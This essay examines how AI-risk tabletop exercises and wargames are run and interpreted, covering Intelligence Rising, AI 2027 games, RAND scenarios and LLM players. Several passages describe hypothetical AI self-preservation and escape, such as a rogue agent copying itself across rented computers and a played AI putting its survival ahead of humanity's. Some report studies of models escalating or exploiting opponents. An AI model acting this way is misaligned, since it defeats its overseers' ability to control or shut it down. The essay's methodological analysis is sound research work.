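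In the morning, virologists, epidemiologists, veterinary specialists and other biomedical experts formed one team, and economists, sociologists, behavioural scientists and communication experts formed another. Both teams received the same request for advice from the Ministry of Health. The goals were to protect access to healthcare and to keep society and the economy running. Without saying so, the biomedical team concentrated on healthcare and the societal team on social and economic life.

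The two sets of advice conflicted over schools, though they had looked complementary at first. In April, after two children had been admitted to hospital and six of their contacts had tested positive, the biomedical team proposed a local lockdown for pupils and families at the affected schools. The societal team had explicitly ruled out closing schools.

The societal team didn't know how dangerous the virus might be, so it invented its own best and worst cases, which differed from the biomedical team's. It also had fewer established guidelines to draw on, and many of its proposals would have taken longer to carry out. The biomedical team gave little thought to the social harm of closing schools.

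In the afternoon the organisers mixed the experts and gave everyone a printed copy of the morning's advice. The biomedical experts explained why they wanted to act while there were still few cases, and their colleagues explained the damage that a lockdown could do. Participants became willing to reconsider their proposals. In April one mixed group soon reached a shared understanding, but another struggled to find common ground.

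Overbosch and colleagues suggest that integrated advice may help overcome such conflicts. Their exercises can't show how much of the improvement came from mixing the experts, because the mixed groups had also spent several more hours on the problem. To find out, organisers could leave some groups unmixed in the afternoon and ask outside judges to compare the advice.

The design is still worth copying because the morning's documents record what each group missed before the others corrected it. The finance ministry could put its AI and cloud specialists in one room and its central bankers in another for the first half-hour. If the bankers' plan assumed that an agent can be switched off at one address, the ministry would learn of this mistake, which the specialists might have corrected in a mixed discussion before anybody wrote it down.

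### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising gives players much more power to change events. In the original tabletop version, two teams represent states, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists five versions for different audiences, including a board game and an online version.

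The game tracks four resources for each team: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. It also has a technology tree, a diagram showing which AI advances depend on which earlier ones. The online version simplifies the tree into two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Some advances create "concerns", harmful side effects that players may be able to reduce.

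A turn covers about two years and goes as follows:

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. A government might block an export, for example, and a company might recruit researchers. The limit forces teams to decide what deserves their attention.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on the technology tree.
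4. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep either their policy actions or their research secret.
5. The facilitator works out the results of everything at once, using the tracked resources, dice and personal judgement, and describes the new state of the world.

Players can try almost anything, so the designers cannot write a rule for every action. When no rule covers an action, the facilitator has to decide the result while the players wait.

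### The same turn with two facilitators

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team stopped all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are.

Suppose two other facilitators faced the same decision. The rest of this turn is invented. The American team announces the export ban and secretly strengthens Alphabet's computer security. The Chinese team spends one action on domestic chip factories and the other on stealing Alphabet's research. The theft is fairly easy to judge, because the facilitator can compare the teams' cyber power and roll a die. But the rules don't give the probability that China will invade Taiwan after an export ban.

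The first facilitator thinks Beijing would treat the ban as a step towards war, so China invades on a roll of 4, 5 or 6. The second thinks Beijing would wait for its own factories, so China invades only on a 6. Both roll a 4. The first group spends the next turn on a war between nuclear powers, and the second spends it on a trade dispute. The players' choices and the dice rolls were identical, so the difference came entirely from what the facilitators believed about China.

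The gap grows over a game. If a similar question comes up in four turns, the chance of at least one invasion is 52% with the second facilitator's odds (1 − (5/6)⁴) and 94% with the first's (1 − (1/2)⁴). A report that "most games ended in war" might mean only that the first facilitator ran most of them.

Facilitators' assumptions also affect reported findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments find it easier to nationalise AI companies in China than in the United States. But when an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. The assumption that nationalisation is harder in the United States may be correct, but the players did not discover it independently.

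The game's design also includes assumptions about AI. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates to show players that it might outpace their expectations, and later judged the faster version surprisingly accurate. As TIME points out, the rules also reflect the designers' belief that very powerful and probably dangerous AI will arrive within a few years. Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, told the magazine he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A strict facilitator is no problem for that purpose, but someone using the game to estimate the chance of war should ask two people to write down their odds separately before each important roll, and publish both sets.

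### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, has run a similar exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

The story starts in a fictional April 2027. An American company has built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project says this is the last point in its published scenario, AI 2027, that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme moves, so the project lets the players decide what happens next.

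In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and another represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Dice determined the AI's values, and in this game it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's.

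When a person plays the AI, the other participants face an opponent who can bargain, hide and change plans. RAND's groups had no such opponent. Using a human player also introduces an error of unknown size. Adler acknowledges that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans. But a player who has just learned that the AI is misaligned may look for a dramatic way to act on that.

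Exercises also helped to produce AI 2027. The project's website credits more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants, while *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough* gives the authors' figure as roughly 25. The exercises and the scenario are not independent evidence, because the early games informed the scenario, which now sets the starting point and pace of progress for later games. If those later games end much as the scenario does, that adds little support for its forecast. They are more informative when players find a plausible way out that the scenario's authors had missed.

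### Deciding what happens

Organisers can decide the result of an action in several ways. The table shows how each method would handle one example, the ministry group's request that a cloud company switch off the rogue agent's machines.

| Method | How the ministry would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The next turn is the same whatever the group does | Good decisions have no effect |
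| Free adjudication | The facilitator judges whether the company agrees | The result depends on one person's beliefs |
| Rule-based adjudication | A written rule says that companies comply within six hours if a minister asks | The rules cannot cover an unexpected idea |
| Matrix adjudication | The facilitator scores the request on set factors, such as legal authority and technical access, and the total gives the odds | Somebody has to choose the factors and their weights |

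A fixed script is well suited to comparing groups, and free adjudication to searching for new options. Written rules let outsiders inspect the assumptions and run the game again.

Matrix adjudication is a compromise. In the form Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, a matrix structures each ruling by factoring in the resources that players have or commit. Wargamers also use "matrix game" for a style in which some players argue that an action should succeed, others argue that it should fail, and the facilitator then sets the odds. This suits a room of experts because their knowledge informs the ruling, but a confident speaker can win better odds than the facts justify.

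Organisers can also appoint a separate team of adjudicators, called a white cell, when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Its members should come from different fields, because people from the same institute might agree with one another too readily.

Many exercises combine these methods. Intelligence Rising uses rules for research and relies on its facilitators' judgement for policy, and the facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI. Learning from each other helped them improve the game but made their experiences less independent. An after-action report should therefore list the rulings that changed the course of each run, who made them and why.

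### Problems with the players

Many Intelligence Rising players were recruited by word of mouth, and a large share came from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, 21 were in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players' knowledge made the games more realistic, but they may also have shared the facilitators' expectations, in which case neither group would have noticed a doubtful assumption.

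People also have trouble portraying those they disagree with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were not good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Any result about what happens after an American election therefore depends partly on how well the players understand the other party. Players, who came mainly from Europe and the United States, were also more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, though the facilitators could not tell whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

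The obvious remedy is to invite the people concerned. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice on five exercises about an authoritarian president. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, some of whom had served in the first Trump administration. If members of a group cannot take part, organisers can ask one of them to review the role description and mark the decisions that look wrong.

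Deference to senior people is harder to detect. A junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a former deputy secretary, especially one playing a role they once held. Nobody has good data on how often this happens in AI exercises. An after-action report that attributes views only to "participants" would hide it, because readers couldn't tell one powerful person's opinion from real agreement.

Organisers can easily guard against participants deferring to the most senior person in the room. Everyone can write down a recommendation before the discussion starts, and the facilitator can ask the most junior person to speak first. If eight people later change their written answers to match a former minister's, the note-taker should record their reasons. Some may have learned something, but the organisers should not count the revised answers as eight independent votes.

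### Language models as players and game masters

Expert time is scarce, so organisers have started to use language models in place of people. Hays and White, in their 2024 proposal *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, write that hiring an outside firm to run a cybersecurity exercise usually costs $30,000 to $50,000, and cite official guidance to allow at least three months for planning. They suggest "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer might spend a short session each week responding to an attack that a model generates and narrates. This is useful practice, but it won't show an engineer working alone where other departments, such as legal, disagree.

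Models can also play the opponent. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had a model play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. Over five turns, covering about 24 hours, the model combined military, economic, diplomatic and media pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations and banned exports of Arctic oil. The attachés then disagreed about whether to keep pressing Russia or show restraint.

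Attachés and outside specialists on Russia found much of this recognisable, but they thought the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk. Wolfe says this was probably because language models tend towards measured, consensus-style answers and because the organisers' prompt included a penalty for escalation. The game also used ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model, and had no human team playing Russia for comparison. It shows that a model can challenge experts in an exercise, but not that it can predict the Kremlin's decisions.

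In other games, models were too aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models representing countries chose from 27 possible actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes involving nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

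But in a December 2024 game about Taiwan, the human council repeatedly raised the stakes while the AI council played defensively, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*. These results don't support a general rule that models escalate, because they come from different models, instructions and lists of allowed actions, each of which can change the outcome.

Different models can behave differently on the same task. *AI Arms and Influence* also describes a tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions about whether to cooperate. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. An organiser's choice of model to play China may therefore unintentionally determine how China acts in the exercise. Running the same turn with several models would reveal these differences.

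A language model can also adjudicate. In a game by Contrary Research, an AI game master processes the actions of five human teams together, updates the state of the world and narrates the results. The teams describe their actions in ordinary language, as players do in Intelligence Rising. The model's rulings will depend on assumptions, such as whether an export ban leads to war, and players may find these harder to question than a human facilitator's.

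Unlike a human facilitator, an AI model can rule on the same turn a hundred times without remembering its earlier answers. If Taiwan is invaded in 15 of one model's hundred rulings and 60 of another's, the organisers learn that the outcome depends heavily on a judgement nobody can check. They can then play both branches or tell readers that the result is fragile. A hundred rulings from one model would be less useful, since they mostly sample the same set of beliefs. Conversely, *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional wargame adjudication to the problem of making AI judges more reliable.

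Some projects replace all the human players with language models. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* has the models play four AI companies competing for computing power, capital and influence, and compares the results with patterns from Intelligence Rising. Agreement between the two only weakly supports either, because both start with companies in a race.

For the finance ministry, an AI model would be most useful before the participants arrive. It could play all ten roles overnight and reveal a flaw in the scenario, such as a cloud company with no reason to wait until Tuesday. It could also play the angry neighbouring government in the second turn. The participants should still be real people, because a model cannot reveal what a particular official believes.

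## Recording the discussion and finding what is new in it

Ten people talking for two hours produce well over 10,000 words, and an after-action report may keep twenty findings, so the people who take and sort the notes greatly influence the result. In the finance ministry's exercise, the cloud company's lawyer said the company would probably switch off the machines if someone senior asked. A hurried note-taker might write "company will comply", leaving out the doubt and the condition. The ministry's analyst could later turn that note into a finding that cloud companies cooperate in a crisis.

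### From notes to findings

A useful note includes the time, the speaker's role, the remark in close to the speaker's own words, and the question that came before it. The note-taker's interpretation belongs in a separate column. A recording would capture more, but officials may speak less freely when they are being recorded. A reasonable compromise is to have two people take notes and compare them the same day.

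The debriefing should start as soon as the last turn ends, while people still remember the reasons for their choices. The facilitator can ask what changed their minds, what information they lacked and which part of the scenario they didn't believe. Here too, everyone should write down their answers before anyone speaks. This is also the easiest time to correct the notes; for example, the lawyer can point out that the company promised nothing.

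Analysts then code the notes, which means giving each remark a category. They can choose the categories beforehand, which makes runs easier to compare, or draw them from the notes, which leaves more room for unexpected ones. In either case, two people should code the same notes separately and check how often they agree. Suppose they sort 100 remarks into "capability" and "other" and agree on 80. If each of them puts half the remarks under "capability", they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, so they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A low score often means that a category is vaguely defined.

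To compare runs, the analysts can draw a grid with a row for each point and a column for each run. Each cell shows whether the group raised the point unprompted or after a question, and is left empty if the group never mentioned it. The empty cells show which points depended on who was in the room.

### RAND's three categories

RAND built its Day After AGI series around three categories. *Key issues* are the judgements on which a group's decisions depend, such as who carried out an attack. *Capabilities* are things participants wish the government had, such as a way to trace an AI agent to its owner. *Playbooks* are plans participants wish somebody had written. A dedicated note-taker listens for all three, and RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes.

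The note-taker records what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they need. Implied needs are partly the analysts' own conclusions. Many participants in the Robot Insurgency scenario thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so widely. Smith and colleagues present this as a reason to build capabilities and resilience beforehand. It could also be a reason not to deploy such AI, but a list of capabilities and playbooks has no obvious place for that conclusion.

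The categories work best on the question of who was responsible for the attack. All four groups discussed it, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
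- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The analysts derived two capabilities from this key issue, namely tracing an AI agent to its origin or owner and finding out whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

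The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance, so a report that keeps only the points common to every group can leave out important ones. In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Participants in only one group pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to talk to everyone. If they were right, the other three groups' plans might have failed as soon as the government tried to contact anyone.

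Two groups discussed how the public would react. Some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need effective messages. A summary saying only that "participants wanted a public messaging strategy" would be accurate but would leave out the main disagreement, about what the message should be.

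### The other RAND scenarios

Two Moonshots begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already built it and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

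*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, ten with 119 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This may be good advice, but it reveals little about AI, because a group facing a natural pandemic might well have ranked it first too. The participants' argument over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors is more specific to the scenario.

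RAND's European branch used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Participants played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the government loses its leverage.

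| Exercise | Runs | What participants had to judge | What they wanted to have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Whether claims about AI capabilities were true, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage | A quick way to check such claims; a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Who had attacked, and what they might attack next | Rapid analysis of AI agents; targeted shutdowns; backups for critical infrastructure |
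| Viral Uplift | 10 | Whether AI is a game changer for biological threats; when to escalate | Biological surveillance; monitoring of proliferation; better intelligence |
| European cyber exercise | 3 | When cyberattacks become a national crisis; how dangerous the model is | Agreed thresholds; independent evaluation of AI; more information from developers |

Three of the four exercises led to the finding that governments struggle to work out for themselves what an AI system can do or has done. In Two Moonshots, participants had to assess the claims of a company and a rival state. In Robot Insurgency, they noted that most of the relevant experts work for private companies. In Europe, they had to rely on the developer's own risk assessments, which might be biased.

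Thirteen runs in four countries make this one of the better-supported findings in the series, but each scenario withholds the information that participants then ask for. Giving some groups a trustworthy technical assessment at the start would be a stronger test. The capability is probably worth paying for if those groups make different decisions, but worth less than participants think if they go on arguing about China in the same way. Smith and colleagues similarly propose future runs of Robot Insurgency in which participants can quickly identify the attacker.

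Comparing scenarios also depends on how analysts separate one finding from another. In their published summary, Shamir and colleagues announce six main issues but list seven. This is probably a slip, but it shows that a count of issues means little without a rule for what counts as one issue.

Girven wrote in 2025 that RAND would eventually combine the results of its scenarios, including another called Cyber Surprise, into practical recommendations. RAND does not appear to have published that synthesis yet. The material for it would include Girven's 52 two-hour runs, which took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run.

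### What the Intelligence Rising facilitators remember

The record of Intelligence Rising covers more games but is much less detailed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, any changes to the format, and how prominent each of eleven themes had been. Facilitators completed the form for 17 games. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games, but much of the study relies on memories that could be up to four years old.

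Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games and asked them three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines recur, and how their own views had changed. Each facilitator wrote bullet-point answers separately. They then sorted the answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard and agreed on labels.

Writing the answers separately was a good precaution because it stopped the facilitators from agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their answers may not have been fully independent. For most patterns, they write "often" or "usually" instead of giving a number of games, and they do not say how many of the three facilitators had listed the pattern on their own. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, so "often" may exaggerate how frequently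 wars and thefts occurred.

The facilitators identified twelve patterns. Teams spied on one another constantly, and many players learned only near the end that a rival had stolen their research. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually sat together and planned as one team, although nobody had told them to, while American companies more often deceived their government. When one side was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the side in second place sometimes attacked to prevent the deployment. Chip supply interruptions slowed AI progress but did not end it.

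Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list the game rules related to most of the patterns, which is very useful because the rules strongly influenced some of them. For example, in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, somebody usually broke the agreement. But after a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and some players might never have thought of cheating without that question.

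The facilitators also found that governments usually reacted too late. Some concentrated on misinformation and data rules even while companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale. This is more informative than the race itself, which is built into the rules, because the players chose how governments responded. However, the limit of two policy actions per turn may have contributed.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators, who also wrote the paper, are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that the players tended to be young, educated and affluent. They also acknowledge that small AI companies play almost no part in the game, although these companies have produced some of the most innovative AI. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the results.

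Running the game also made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This is evidence that the game can persuade even the people who wrote its rules, but it is weak evidence about the risk of war, because the wars they watched depended partly on their own rulings.

### A test for what an exercise has added

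An organiser can judge an exercise's findings by asking where each one came from. There are four possible sources, and the finance ministry's exercise has an example of each.

| Origin | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the scenario | It appears in the briefing or follows from the rules | The agent copies itself onto rented computers |
| Prompted by the facilitator | It first comes up in a question, a list of options or a ruling | Copies abroad keep running after the shutdown |
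| Prior opinion | Participants wrote it down before the session | The central bank's official believes that the cyber agency can order a shutdown |
| Produced by play | It appears only when participants have to decide something together | Three institutions discover that their beliefs about shutdowns conflict |

Many findings combine several claims with different origins, so it helps to separate the claims before checking them. The checks should follow the order of the table, so that a claim counts as produced by play only if nothing else explains it. They require the scenario text, good notes and the participants' written views from before the exercise. Without those views, nobody can reliably tell a prior opinion from a new idea.

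Groups can talk themselves into mistakes, so a finding produced by play can still be wrong. The organisers don't need an exercise to collect opinions that participants already held, even correct and important ones, because they could ask for them by email.

#### Robot Insurgency: the response depends on the attacker

One of the three claims in Smith and colleagues' main finding is that the government needs to know who is responsible for an attack. The scenario produced this claim, because it withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and made how to handle that uncertainty one of the decisions the group had to discuss.

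Another conclusion is that different attackers call for different responses. This probably came partly from the briefing, since the scenario mentioned military options against states, and partly from prior opinion, since most security officials would probably have said the same before the exercise.

The remaining claim is that the responses are incompatible, because confronting China would ruin the cooperation needed against a rogue AI. This is the claim most likely to have come from playing the exercise. Someone who is sure that China was responsible has no reason to plan for cooperation, so the conflict becomes obvious only when people who suspect different culprits have to agree on one recommendation. The conflict also gave participants a reason to look for no-regret measures. The exercise supports the recommendation to invest in attribution less than it seems to, because the scenario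 made attribution the obvious problem.

#### Intelligence Rising: nobody delays deployment

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games. Neither this prompt nor the prior opinions of the many players who already knew about AI safety explain the result, because both pushed players towards caution.

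The rules might explain why teams refuse to wait. Teams have victory conditions, and rivals often reach the same level of AI in the final turn, so a team that waits then has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. The finding is best described as a result of play under strong pressure from the rules. To measure that pressure, the organisers could tell some groups that the game will continue for two more turns after the first deployment. The result will be much more interesting if those teams still refuse to wait.

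The finding also covers only the last step, so it would be wrong to summarize it as "players never slow down". In some games, players paused AI development before reaching the most advanced level, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe.

### What repeated runs can show

A point that comes up in all four runs of an exercise could be one that only about 47% of groups would raise, and the same calculation works for any number of runs. If a share *p* of all possible groups would raise a point, the chance that *n* random groups all raise it is *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the lowest share compatible with the result at 95% confidence, 0.05^(1/n):

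| Number of runs, all raising the point | Lowest compatible share of groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The limits in the table are one-sided. All four groups discussed attribution, and the usual two-sided 95% interval for four out of four starts lower than the table's limit, at about 40%. Two of the four groups discussed public messaging, for which the interval runs from about 7% to 93%. The two intervals overlap so much that public messaging could be as common a concern as attribution.

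Silence on a point is equally hard to interpret. If none of four groups mentions it, up to 53% of all groups might still raise it. An organiser who concludes after four runs that "nobody thinks of backup communications" could easily hear about them in the fifth.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by searching the notes for whatever all the groups have in common. Suppose that ten separate points each have a 50% chance of coming up in any run. The chance that a given point comes up in all four runs is one in 16, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 48% (1 − (15/16)¹⁰). Writing down the expected findings before the first run would let analysts distinguish predictions that came true from patterns they noticed afterwards.

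The groups are not chosen at random. They also share a scenario, a set of analysts and often a professional network, so ten runs may contain much less information than ten independent ones. To sharpen the discussion, RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its list of options between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare.

More importantly, the 47% is a share of groups playing this scenario, not of real crises. Even if all 100 out of 100 groups asked for better attribution, this would only show what such people say when they don't know who attacked them, not how likely the attack is.

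After a few runs, organisers usually learn more by changing the exercise than by repeating it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used its second AI exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Such a test can reveal faults in the draft, such as an instruction that two companies read differently. Another open discussion might only have confirmed that people want a playbook.

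### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply these checks only if the organisers publish enough about their work. A short appendix could cover the following:

- **What participants received.** This includes the scenario, the list of options, the facilitator's planned questions and any changes between runs. If some details are dangerous, the organisers can say what they removed.
- **How many runs took place.** According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its centre has run hundreds of these simulations. The four sets of results in the table above cover 23. If organisers report only some of their runs, they should explain how they chose them.
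- **What records exist.** "43 games, with forms for 17" is much more informative than "43 games".
- **Who analysed the notes.** Readers should know whether the analysts also designed or ran the exercise, whether they worked separately at first and how they settled disagreements.
- **Where each finding came from.** For each one, the organisers should give the number of groups that raised it, which groups they were, and whether the facilitator or the scenario had raised it first.
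- **Who disagreed.** A minority view may be the most useful thing in the notes, as with the single group that doubted the telephones would work.
- **What participants thought beforehand.** This means the written views that the organisers collected before the session.
- **Which expected findings never appeared.** Organisers rarely have a reason to mention these unless they promised to at the start.
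- **Who paid.** Smith and colleagues name the donors behind their work, several of whom also fund work on AI risk, and state that donors have no influence on the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that facilitators received a fixed fee for games with paying clients.

Organisers can publish all this without naming anyone. "Two of the three former deputy secretaries disagreed" may identify people in a small group, but "two of the 11 participants disagreed, both former officials" usually won't. If that is still too revealing, they can ask the people concerned to approve the wording.

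## What a plausible scenario shows about real-world risk

Suppose the finance ministry's after-action report calls a rogue AI agent in the payment system "a plausible threat". One reader may take this to mean that such an agent could exist, another that it probably will, and a third that the ministry needs new powers. These are separate claims, and an exercise supports some much better than others.

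| Claim | What an exercise contributes | What would test the claim better |
|---|---|---|
| The event is possible | Specialists may spot a step that cannot work | Experiments on real systems |
| Experts find it plausible | The judgement of the people in the room | A survey of experts who had no part in the exercise |
| It is likely | Almost nothing | Historical rates, scored forecasts, measured capabilities |
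| Institutions would handle it badly | Examples of confusion and conflicting plans | Real incidents, full-scale exercises, the law itself |
| A given measure would help | Objections and side effects that the designers missed | Comparing groups that have the measure with groups that don't |

An exercise can rule out a scenario more easily than it can show that one is possible. The ministry's scenario fails as written if the cloud company's lawyer explains that nobody can rent a hundred machines without passing an identity check. But if nobody objects, the scenario may still contain a mistake that no one present was qualified to see. A single test in which a real agent got through the identity check would show that this step is possible.

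Exercises are most useful for judging how institutions would respond, because the participants belong to those institutions. Even then, a group can do badly in a two-hour exercise because it has no staff, no telephones and no time to read the relevant law.

### NTI's first finding

The first finding of the Munich exercise is that its engineered pandemic is a plausible, high-consequence scenario that experts find deeply concerning and worth acting soon to prevent. This is a judgement of plausibility and a recommendation, but a hurried reader could easily add a claim about likelihood. According to Severance and colleagues, several participants saw the scenario as one of those events that worry security professionals "despite their assumed low probability", where "low" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten million.

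Participants based their judgement partly on existing and emerging biological design tools, which they thought offered feasible ways to engineer a pathogen with new properties. They also pointed to two real programmes, those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and of al-Qaeda at Tarnak Farms. These programmes are strong evidence that some groups want biological weapons, but both failed. Participants said that such groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities caught them in time. The fictional group has trained virologists and nobody catches it before the release, so the scenario removes both obstacles that participants thought had stopped the real groups.

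NTI's biosecurity specialists wrote the scenario with help from outside modellers, and they had every reason to make it plausible. When other specialists call it plausible, they mostly confirm that the writers succeeded. The panel was also not fully independent, since one of the 14 participants was a former president of NTI and NTI's chief executive co-chaired the session.

Such a verdict can add little evidence that a scenario is feasible. Suppose expert panels call 95% of feasible scenarios plausible, along with 80% of carefully written scenarios that contain a hidden flaw. The verdict then multiplies the odds that a scenario is feasible by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability to 54%. The 80% is invented, but organisers could measure the real rate by giving specialists several scenarios, some with a deliberate mistake, and counting how many of the flawed ones they accept.

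### Plausible steps and an unlikely whole

An attack like the one in the Munich scenario requires at least five steps. A group must have both the intention and the expertise, obtain the materials unnoticed, engineer a virus that works as designed, and release it before anybody intervenes, and the virus must then spread around the world. If each step has a 50% chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A specialist could call every step plausible even though the attack would fail about 97 times in 100. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of the whole sequence is about 33%.

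Each step's probability should be estimated "given that all the earlier ones have happened", because a group that has managed to recruit virologists and buy equipment is probably better than average at everything else. Its chance of completing the next step is therefore higher than that of a randomly chosen group, and multiplying the average chances gives a total that is too low. Splitting the story into more steps can cause the same error. Five steps at 80% each give 33% and ten give 11%, although nobody has learned anything new about the attack. Smaller steps should usually get higher probabilities, but people often find it hard to say 97%.

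The 3% is also a chance per attempt. If one group makes a serious attempt every five years, the risk is about 0.6% a year. The annual risk therefore depends on how often groups make attempts, which the exercise doesn't cover.

Even if one detailed scenario is unlikely, the general danger may not be small, because there may be many routes to the same disaster. In the Munich scenario, investigators find that the group had drafted alternative plans, including one based on the 1918 influenza virus. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). Real routes share obstacles, such as the need for a laboratory, so their combined chance would be lower.

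### How imagining a crisis changes estimates

Participants in an exercise spend hours picturing one possible future. Psychologists have found that imagining an event much more briefly can change people's expectations. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did.

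In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but it didn't affect their predictions of the team's season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the event they had imagined. Explaining it made no further difference, so imagining the event seems to have been enough.

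The two experiments suggest that participants' estimates could rise after a session because they imagined the scenario, even if nobody presented a new argument. Both experiments involved students and concerned familiar events, so an organiser can't use them to predict how much a pandemic exercise would change an epidemiologist's estimates.

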